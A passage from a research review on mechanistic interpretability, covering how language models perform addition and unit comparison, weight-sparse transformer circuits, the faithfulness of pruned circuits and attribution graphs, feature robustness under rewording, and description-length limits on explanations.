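Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B too, along with Llama3.1-8B, and started from the way the models represent numbers. They found that they could approximate a model's vector for a number *a* with nine functions:

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

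A circle combined with a straight line gives a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The helix here combines four circles with one line. The number 36 sits in the same place as 6, 16 and 26 on the circle with period 10, and between 35 and 37 on the circle with period 100. The researchers also had to fit a separate direction in the model's activations for each of the helix's functions, so the helix has more than the nine parameters often attributed to it.

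The researchers tested the helix by activation patching, putting the fitted vector into the model in place of the real one. In GPT-J, patching in the real vector raised the score of the right answer by at most 8.34. The largest increase was 7.21 with the helix, 6.13 with nine principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most), and 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. When the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no such effect.

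At the "=" position, a helix for the sum *a* + *b* did better in some layers than 27 principal components. Principal components capture whatever varies most, whether or not the answer depends on it, so this suggests that the helix isolates what the model actually uses. In GPT-J, the work seems to proceed in three stages:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the "=" position.
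2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for *a* + *b*.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the score of the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this process with the clock algorithm from modular addition. They suspect that the second stage uses the same trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that computation. The name is therefore partly conjecture, because that computation is what would make the process a clock. The helix for the sum also fit less well in Llama3.1-8B, which they think probably uses a modified algorithm.

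*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that wave patterns in number representations are universal across language models, but that models with similar representations can still differ fundamentally in functional structure. Finding these patterns is therefore not enough to show how a model adds.

A model has good reason to use circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors, with an *R*² of 0.997, and tried adding numbers by adding their positions along it. For answers up to 100, this was right less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 percent. Neighboring numbers are so close together on the line that even small errors lead to the wrong one. A circle with only ten positions has more room between them.

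### Do the two accounts conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on arithmetic into studies that find algorithms and studies that find heuristics. For the algorithmic side, it cites attention heads that handle carrying in models with 7 billion parameters.

Both papers find that a few attention heads copy the numbers to the last position and that around 1 percent of the neurons there do most of the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the inputs of the important neurons in GPT-J with waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. A neuron that is active only near the peaks of a wave in *a* + *b* with period 10 responds to sums with a particular last digit. With a period of 2, it responds to either odd or even sums, and with a period of 100, it responds to sums in a particular range. Many of the heuristics are what one would expect from neurons that read a helix,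 so the papers largely describe the same process at different levels.

Each account also leaves something out. The helix has no circle with period 8, so it doesn't explain a neuron that responds to answers divisible by 8. It also did worse than principal components when GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, which means the number vectors contain more than the helix. The heuristic account leaves 9 percent of the top neurons unclassified, and it describes when a neuron is active without explaining how the neuron detects a property of the sum.

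The two groups also tested GPT-J on different problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99 and added a short instruction to the prompt, and GPT-J got 80.5 percent of the sums right. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 with no instruction, and GPT-J got 23 percent right. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so it may well process larger numbers differently.

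The important disagreement for compact explanations is whether a short formula generates the cues. In GPT-J, one seems to do so only roughly. The formula for each neuron's input has 27 fitted numbers, so the 4,587 neurons the researchers fitted require about 124,000 in total. When these fits replaced the real inputs, the neurons kept roughly 75 percent of their performance. The fits use far fewer numbers than the 19 million input weights of the same neurons, but still too many for anyone to work through by hand. "GPT-J adds by rotating numbers on circles" briefly describes the strategy but leaves out most of what someone would need to predict a particular answer.

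### Tracing 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59, using transcoder features in place of neurons. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the result, going from "about 36 plus about 60" to "near 92". The other deals only with the last digits. A feature active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths favor 95.

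The researchers call features such as the one for 6 and 9 lookup tables, and they show why the model needs something of the kind. A neuron or feature adds up its inputs before it decides whether to be active, so its total input for *a* + *b* has the form *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*), plus a constant. Suppose it were meant to detect sums equal to 5. Whatever *g* and *h* are,

[*g*(1) + *h*(4)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(3)] = [*g*(1) + *h*(3)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(4)]

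If both totals on the left are high enough to activate the feature, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't equal 5. A model can't detect a sum in one step from separate information about the two numbers, but it can first detect particular pairs of digits and then combine the results. GPT-J might do this in the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, but it may use another method.

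Interventions mostly supported the account. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The trace correctly showed that the last digit would change, but did not always predict the new digit.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that isn't written as a sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where a volume's year is its number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the feature can't simply be part of a stored answer to 36 + 59. When asked how it got 95, Claude wrongly said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

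*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same types of features in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including one that tracks the last digit of the sum, which suggests that these features are not artifacts of the transcoder. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for separate digit positions and confirmed their role by intervening on them, but it describes a unified account of how language models do basic arithmetic as an open problem.

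### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied a task with a very short exact rule. To compare *r*₁ of one unit with *r*₂ of another, compute

margin = (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sizes of the units. The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using logarithms to base 10, the number part is 1.96 and the unit part is −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger.

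They tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero. The researchers then tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer over the other. These are their *R*² values for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Used to predict the model's preference | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
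| The exact margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The exact margin hardly varies among close comparisons, so it was bound to predict the model's preferences less well there. But that doesn't explain why two crude cues predict those preferences so well.

Sasaki and colleagues also looked for directions in the activations that represent the number difference and the unit difference, and replaced the values along them with values from other problems. The answers changed as predicted more often than when they replaced other variables, such as the two quantities converted to a common scale. This is good evidence that the models compare numbers with numbers and units with units, but not that they do so roughly. The two differences add up to the exact margin, so a model that computed both precisely would pass the same test and make no mistakes.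 The case for heuristics therefore depends on the predictions in the table.

They warn that neither their methods nor their findings "uniquely identify the computational mechanism". The warning applies equally to the helix and the bag of heuristics, since researchers have shown only that each explains the results better than the alternatives they thought to test.

All these findings concern quick answers. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason often converted the units explicitly when it wrote out its thinking. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) points out that commercial models often pass larger calculations to a separate tool.

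### How long the list grows

A set of heuristics doesn't fit the direct-fit picture very well. Hasson and colleagues had in mind averaging over nearby examples, but a heuristic such as "the sum ends in 5" covers 1,000 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and those sums are spread over the whole range. The set isn't a single rule either, because no heuristic gives the answer on its own. A person can easily understand each heuristic, so how far interpretability can go here depends on how many there are.

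Llama3-8B needs about 3,200 late-layer neurons for the 90,601 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300, or one neuron for every 28 sums. For the 10,000 sums of numbers below 100, Kantamneni and Tegmark used 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, and the Anthropic researchers found 2,931 prominent features in a smaller model of their own. These counts come from different models and cutoffs, so they don't show how the number of neurons or features grows with the number of sums. Researchers could find out by counting the neurons one model needs as the numbers get larger, and checking whether the count levels off, as it would if the model used a procedure, or grows in proportion to the number of sums.

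Whether a model needs more cues to handle larger numbers probably depends on the kind of cue. A table of last digits needs 100 entries whatever the size of the numbers, but range cues must become more numerous or less precise as the range grows. Ordinary text uses narrower cues less often, which may partly explain why removing rarely used weight directions from OLMo-2 damaged its arithmetic.

Grouping the cues automatically shortens the list but doesn't yet make it informative. *ADAG* (2026) presents machine-named clusters of addition components, such as "sums near 90", "first operand 13" and "sums equaling 123", with numbers as high as 247. Two clusters are both named "correct diverse addition", and a reader would learn almost nothing from that name.

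*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model to name groups of features on about 200 addition problems. Nearly all the names described tokens in the text or numbers in general, such as "year digits", and almost none mentioned an arithmetic step. The names still scored well on standard measures of interpretability. Evidently, labels can score well by describing individual parts even when they leave out what the parts do together.

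### Predicting the mistakes

A faulty step in column subtraction leads to predictable wrong answers, but the heuristic account doesn't yet let us predict a model's errors in this way. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, and found that the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average. But those neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost. Some neurons don't respond to every problem they should, and others favor the right answer only weakly. We therefore can't predict which problems the model will get wrong from a list of cues without their strengths.

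The helix is better at predicting the kind of mistake. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was too low by exactly 10 in 46 percent of cases and too high by exactly 10 in 28 percent. The model's scores for the possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the highest-scoring wrong answers are 10 away from the right one. Missed carries don't explain the low answers, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

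Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 92.7 percent of the time. A wrong digit chosen at random would match 44.4 percent of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits have the right parity. The model's wrong answers were also off by only 1.1 percent on average. Its answers seem to preserve rough size and parity better than the exact digit, as one would expect if separate cues carried them. But the researchers measured only outputs, and Llama and Gemma models showed no preference for the right parity, so an explanation of one model's mistakes may not apply to another, even on the same problems.

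People can predict failures most easily in the quantity comparisons. There are only two main cues, so anyone can tell from the question whether the larger number comes with the smaller unit, and roughly whether the two differences cancel. To predict a failure on 226 − 68, they would have to add up the contributions of thousands of neurons, and even the total separates right answers from wrong ones only slightly.

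## Compact circuits in language models and how faithful they are

Llama3-8B uses thousands of neurons to add and subtract, too many for anyone to work through by hand. Other behaviors of language models may need far fewer parts. Since 2022, researchers have found small circuits in an existing model, in models trained to have few connections, and in replacement models of a commercial system. It is less clear whether these circuits match what the full models do, or whether the behaviors researchers picked are typical.

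### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups by function. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has already occurred. Others carry this information to the last position, where it steers the attention of the "name mover" heads away from "John" and towards "Mary", which they copy.

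When the researchers fixed all the other heads at their average outputs, the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured as the difference between the two scores. But they left every MLP running without explaining any of them, and the MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in GPT-2's layers. Each head also has nearly 200,000 weights, and saying that a head "copies a name" describes what those weights achieve without explaining how. The circuit also failed the researchers' hardest test, which searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently.

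### Training a model to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits made of single neurons and single weights. Ordinary models spread each task over too many weights for this, so the team trained new models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron in these models can read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers in the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many channels.

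They also gave the models a separate table that adjusts each token's score according to the token before it. Without the table, the sparse weights would have had to store these statistics about pairs of tokens. The table is easy to interpret, but the sparse weights look tidy partly because it holds some of the memorized material.

To test the models, they wrote 20 tasks that each have two possible answers. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them in different ways. For each task they then searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A node in these circuits is one neuron, one attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. The search gives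 each node a switch and adjusts the switches to minimize

task loss + *c* × (number of nodes switched on)

where *c* sets the price of a node. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activation over the training text. The search stops at a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86 percent.

On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model (one with no weights forced to zero) that predicted ordinary code equally well. Switching off only a circuit's nodes in the full sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

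### Closing a quotation

Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does the task almost perfectly:

1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP become active. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that there is a quotation mark. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it records the type.
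2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer searches for positions where the detector is active. It finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position.
3. A positive value raises the score of the double mark and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

Someone who knows these three steps can predict the model's answer on the task's prompts without a computer, whatever text the string contains. The weights also show how the head finds the opening mark, whereas the GPT-2 circuit was described only at the level of whole heads. The explanation is less complete for the rest of the model's behavior. Of the four main components' 41 edges, 32 play no part in this task. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training text.

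### Counting brackets

In the bracket task, the model sees an unfinished Python list and has to end it with "]" if it is flat, or "]]" if it is a list inside another list. The model's method is simple but flawed. A detector becomes active at every opening bracket. An attention head then spreads its attention almost evenly over everything so far, which gives an average:

depth signal ≈ (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens so far)

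A second head compares this signal with a threshold and favors "]]" if the signal is higher.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has a signal of 0.1 and a nested one with two has 0.2, so the model gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list's signal has dropped to 0.05, and the model closes it with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full model. They also predicted that stray opening brackets in a comment above a flat list would raise the signal, and the model did end the flat list with "]]".

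The researchers used the explanation to predict mistakes on a kind of input they had not used to find the circuit, and the unpruned model made those mistakes. This is better evidence for the explanation than a high faithfulness score. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. That fits with them taking an average too, but many other methods would also get worse as lists get longer, so it doesn't tell us much about how dense models count.

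The published circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, partly because Gao and colleagues simplified it. They merged parts that seemed redundant and left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, after checking that replacing the removed parts with simple substitutes reduced accuracy only slightly. The components they kept have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and those they left out have another 1,217.

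The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program first gives it a value. When the variable reappears, a later head uses the name to find that place and copies the type from there. This is close to what an induction head does. Gao and colleagues describe the circuit as only partly untangled.

### What sparsity costs

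Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block save almost no time. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones, and they had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

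To help explain a dense model, they therefore trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to use a single mark where it should have used a double one. A similar change to a channel for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. So the dense model represents these properties in a form that researchers can change through the sparse one. This doesn't show that the dense model computes them in the same way, particularly because training pushed the sparse model to match it.

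### Circuits that the full model does not use

Pruning can produce a circuit that works by a method the full model never uses. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. On one of three tasks, however, the advantage over a dense model was small, and not every sparse model had it. Drori then tested whether the circuits matched the models.

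In one task, about 10 nodes were enough to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori then searched for a circuit that does a nonsensical task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The full model had no such ability for the circuit to explain, so the search must have built the behavior from parts that normally do something else.

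A second task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The right pronoun matches the first name's gender, but if the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori pruned on opposite-gender sentences only and then tested on sentences where both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81 percent of these, so it must mostly follow the first name. Many of the 77 circuits that had passed the pruning test gave the right answer almost no probability because they used the second name instead.

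Some nodes also changed meaning. One was active on male names in the full model and on female names in the circuit. Elsewhere, the full model found the name by attending to it, while the circuit attended evenly to every word and relied on neurons that were nearly inactive except on names.

This can happen in at least two ways. Transformers rescale their activations before each layer, so when pruning removes most of the activity, the rescaling amplifies what is left, and a weak signal can become decisive. When Drori kept the rescaling as it was in the full model, the circuits became much larger. A reader who commented on the post suggested that the search can also switch off important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. To prevent this, the reader proposed letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch off, so that a circuit passes only if it works whichever ones are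 missing.

Drori objects to the pruning method, not to sparse training. Drori also set discarded nodes to zero instead of their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. But even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes when averages were used. The quotation and bracket circuits are better supported than most because Gao and colleagues checked them by hand with activation patching, and the bracket circuit also predicted new mistakes. The evidence for the other 17 tasks comes only from pruning, so the sixteenfold difference in size could change under a stricter test.

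### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim chose weights at random, instead of choosing a task, and investigated what each weight was for. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to describe those places. One such program picks out the words "import" and "from".

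To test a description, they switched the weight back on only where the description applies and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = 1 − (*L*(restored) − *L*(full)) / (*L*(ablated) − *L*(full))

Here *L* is the loss on the text. A description passed if restoring the weight where the description applied recovered at least 75 percent of the loss, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent, and the description applied to no more than half of the text. The last condition excludes empty descriptions such as "everywhere". The test was then repeated on ten new samples of text.

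| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the nonzero weights. Testing on the original text makes the dense models look far more interpretable than they are, because most of their descriptions fit only the sample they came from. Among the sparse models' weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed on new text. The figures vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, but the four models always ranked in the same order.

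The weights were sampled at random, so they weren't chosen for being easy to describe. Even in the best case, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description, although some may have a role that this kind of program can't express. The descriptions specify when a weight matters but not what it computes, and most only check for one or a few tokens. A sparse model has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, so even a complete set of such descriptions would resemble the heuristics in Llama3-8B more than a short program.

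### Sparse parts in ordinary models

In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoided special training by rewriting the weights of finished models. They approximate a weight matrix *W* by the product of two matrices *A* and *B* that are mostly zeros. For an input *h*, the output is then

*hW* ≈ Σᵢ (*h* · *a*ᵢ) *b*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is a column of *A* and *b*ᵢ is a row of *B*. Each term is a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others, and researchers can switch it on or off separately. An exact factorization into dense matrices would also split *W* into units, but each would connect to nearly every channel.

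The method matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1 percent of the data, and its circuits needed fewer connections. It worked on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which is far larger than any model that sparse training has reached. But in most experiments, including those on Qwen3.5-27B, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix, so those circuits describe one step of the computation. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 Small, and had to fine-tune the new weights afterward. They also tested the method on familiar tasks, including the indirect-object task from 2022.

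*Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) went back to special training but limited the number of active neurons instead of the weights. Each of the model's five layers has 8,192 MLP neurons, and only the 8 most active can affect any one token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95 percent of that probability, and removing those 11 from the full model left 20 percent. On 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer reached 95 percent, and the median was 12. Only 40 neurons can be active at any one token, so the design itself keeps circuits small. The ablations set neurons to zero, as Drori's did.

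In the same paper, the researchers trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. A dense network can therefore carry out a sparse computation in a form that nobody could read neuron by neuron. But this network was trained to copy a sparse one, and an ordinary dense network may not be carrying out a sparse computation at all.

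### Attribution graphs

For production models, the main method is still to trace a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues use theirs to draw an *attribution graph* for one prompt, which shows how strongly each active feature pushes on later ones and on the answer. They first run the original model on the prompt, then fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of activations at the values from that run. The input to a later feature is then a sum of the influences of earlier ones, even across tokens. The corrections for what the transcoder misses appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which have effects like any other node but can't be interpreted or traced to a cause.

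Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about a fifth, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group similar features by hand to produce simple diagrams, which summarize a pruned graph of a replacement model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path goes from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which together with "capital" lead to "Austin". A second path goes from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through the Texas features. To check the longer path, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features found with a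 prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had only stored a link between Dallas and Austin, this swap would not have produced California's capital.

A general method (find the city's state, then that state's capital) and a shortcut for a particular case can contribute to the same answer. The general method relies on stored facts, so an explanation of it can be short only if it leaves out the list of cities, states and capitals.

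Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published examples are success cases and that even these capture only a small part of the mechanism. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, for instance, they found features for the planned rhyme word before the second line began, but only in about half of the poems. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word.

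Fixing the attention patterns leaves a large gap, because the resulting graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. In the quotation circuit, the graph would show that the type of opening mark reaches the end of the string, but not how the head comes to attend to that mark, which is half of the explanation.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made circuit tracing available for popular open-weight models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reported that circuits built from a model's own MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. Tracing neurons directly would remove the need for a replacement model and its error nodes, but it would still leave attention unexplained.

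### Changing one word

An explanation that comes from a replacement model should survive a harmless change to the prompt. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of open models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording, using the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 20 that share *k* features have an overlap of *k*/(40 − *k*). These are results for the layer where the overlap was lowest:

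| Replacement | One word changed to a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means that only 8 or 9 of the 20 features stayed in the set. This was the lowest overlap among nine combinations of model and replacement, and the other eight ranged from 0.37 to 0.70. In one example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen pointed to the biological sense of "culture". After a small rewording they pointed to workplace culture, so someone who relied on them to screen requests would have let the reworded request through.

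Not all of this can be blamed on the replacement. GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed in 21 percent of the cases where only one word was different, so features that changed in those cases may have reflected a real change in the model. Synonyms also rarely mean exactly the same thing, so it makes sense for a model to represent which word was in the input. Ladner and Althoff also point out the opposite problem, that a useless replacement whose features never change would get a perfect score.

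They therefore measured faithfulness more directly. For each layer they defined a region that contains the activations for all the reworded prompts, and used a program that proves properties of neural networks to find a number δ such that

|MLP(*h*) − transcoder(*h*)| ≤ δ

for every output channel and every *h* in the region. For autoencoders, the left side is the difference between the activations and their reconstruction. In GPT-2 the gap was substantial in every layer and larger in later ones. This wasn't just because the proofs were too cautious, since the largest errors they could find by searching also grew.

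Training the replacement with this test in mind cut the proven limit on the error by about 90 percent for an autoencoder in GPT-2's sixth layer, and cut the average number of active features by 81 percent, to 13.9. But the proofs could still guarantee survival under a rewording for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features. Ladner and Althoff think this is mostly because GPT-2 itself is fragile. That is plausible, but the region the proofs cover also includes blends of activations that no real sentence produces, so more features may survive in practice than the proofs can guarantee. They have also verified layers only one at a time, and the region for the sixth layer is still about five times too small to connect with neighboring layers in a proof about the whole model.

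None of this directly affects the weight-sparse circuits, because they consist of the model's own weights. Their weak point is pruning, whereas an attribution graph can misrepresent the model even before it is pruned.

### What a compact circuit refutes

The bracket circuit is evidence against the strong ceiling, the claim that no behavior of a network has a compact explanation. The model learned to predict code in general, and a few sentences about the circuit were enough to predict the model's mistakes. But the circuit doesn't show that the model went beyond interpolation, because averaging over brackets works on lists of ordinary length and fails on long ones, as Hasson and colleagues would expect from direct fit. Like the five-term polynomial for the sine curve, the circuit is short but doesn't contain the true rule. It is therefore evidence against step 3 of the argument, that a network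 without a general rule has no compact explanation, but not against step 1.

A defender of the weak ceiling can reply, largely correctly, that researchers chose easy behaviors. All 20 Python tasks have two possible answers and a rule that a programmer could state in a sentence, and Gao and colleagues say they picked the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity. To estimate how much of a model's behavior has a compact explanation, someone would have to draw prompts at random from ordinary text, look for a circuit for each, and count the failures. Lindsey and colleagues' figure of a quarter comes closest to such an estimate, but they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying.

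A small circuit for a single prompt does not show that the whole network can be explained compactly. A network that had stored every case separately could also have a small circuit for each prompt, since retrieving one stored case takes few parts. A circuit shortens the explanation only if it covers many prompts. The quotation circuit does, because the same 12 nodes handle every string in the task. The 11 neurons that predict "eat" may not cover many prompts, and nobody has reported how many different circuits that model would need for all its predictions.

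The other objection is that these models are simple because training forced them to be. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that sparse and dense models are not so different: the tokens that one predicts poorly tend to be the ones the other predicts poorly, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starts. But this is evidence about behavior, and two models can predict the same tokens poorly for different reasons. Sparse models also need more computation, which suggests that dense weights are useful. Dense weights might only store the same circuits more efficiently, or they might hold many weak cues that a sparse model can't hold. The work of Yan and colleagues on ordinary models could help decide between these explanations if it extends from single matrices to whole models.

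Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description". The failures so far don't establish this. When an attribution graph makes no sense, the model may have no compact mechanism for that prompt, but the transcoder may also lack the right features, or the important step may have been in the attention patterns. Researchers could distinguish these causes by retrying the same failed prompts with each new method. If the share they can explain keeps rising, the tools were the main obstacle. If it levels off while the replacement models become more faithful, the better explanation is that the model has no compact mechanism for the remaining prompts.

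## How short a faithful explanation can be, and whether people can use it

Most of the circuits researchers have worked through by hand have a few dozen parts at most, while the weights of the most advanced models fill terabytes. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that this difference in size makes full understanding unlikely. Researchers want a description of a huge model that is detailed but that a person can still grasp, ideally within short-term memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to a paragraph. If someone did, it might mean that a far smaller model could have done the same job.

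### The compression argument

Description length gives this argument an exact form. Let *f* be the function a network computes, and let *K*(*f*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A complete and exact explanation *E* settles the network's output on every input, so a fixed program that follows such explanations could compute *f* from *E*. Therefore

length of *E* ≥ *K*(*f*) − *c*

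where *c* is the length of the fixed program. However clever researchers are, they can't get below this limit without leaving something out.

A network's weight file is one description of the function it computes, so the file's size gives only an upper limit on *K*(*f*). A much shorter description may exist, just as a program of a few lines can print a terabyte of the digits of pi. The network that learned addition modulo 113 uses a five-frequency formula that a much smaller network could carry out, but training may need the larger network to find it. So a compact explanation would imply that a smaller model is possible, as Hendrycks and Hiscott say, but engineers might have no way to train that model directly.

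Training gives another upper limit. Anyone who reran the same training program on the same data with the same random seed would get the same weights, apart from rounding differences between machines:

*K*(*f*) ≤ length of program + length of data + length of seed + a constant

This is an exact version of the "glass box" view, on which people should understand networks through their design and training. The limit doesn't help with a language model, because 15 trillion training tokens take up far more space than 8 billion weights. A network that learns Go only by playing against itself uses no outside data, so the rules, the training program and the seed describe it completely. That description is short, but nobody could use it to explain a single move without repeating all of the training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly point out that zip files are shorter than the originals but no easier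 to understand.

Very small networks can also be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, presents uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. All the weights of such a model would fit on about three printed pages, so length can't explain why it is hard to interpret.

### Forty thousand hours of reading

At the storage limit that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold at most 3.6 gigabytes. At 6 bytes a word, that is 600 million words of text. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 40,000 hours to read it, or about 20 years of full-time work. Ordinary English prose would need about eight times as many words to hold the same content, because it is repetitive and carries only about one bit of information per letter.

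The calculation assumes that the model's capacity is full of incompressible data, such as the random tokens that Morris and colleagues used. A model trained on text may use much of its capacity for general rules or for several overlapping versions of one rule, or may leave much of it unused. Nobody knows the proportions in a large model, so 40,000 hours is an estimate of how long the explanation would take in a bad case, not a measurement from a real model.

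Even in the bad case, people might be able to use the explanation. Nobody reads an encyclopedia from beginning to end before looking something up. With a sorted index, a reader could find one entry among 600 million in about 30 yes-or-no steps. So we need to separate the length of the whole explanation from the length of the part that bears on one answer:

| What the network contains | Whole explanation | Part needed for one answer |
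|---|---|---|
| A general procedure | Short | Short |
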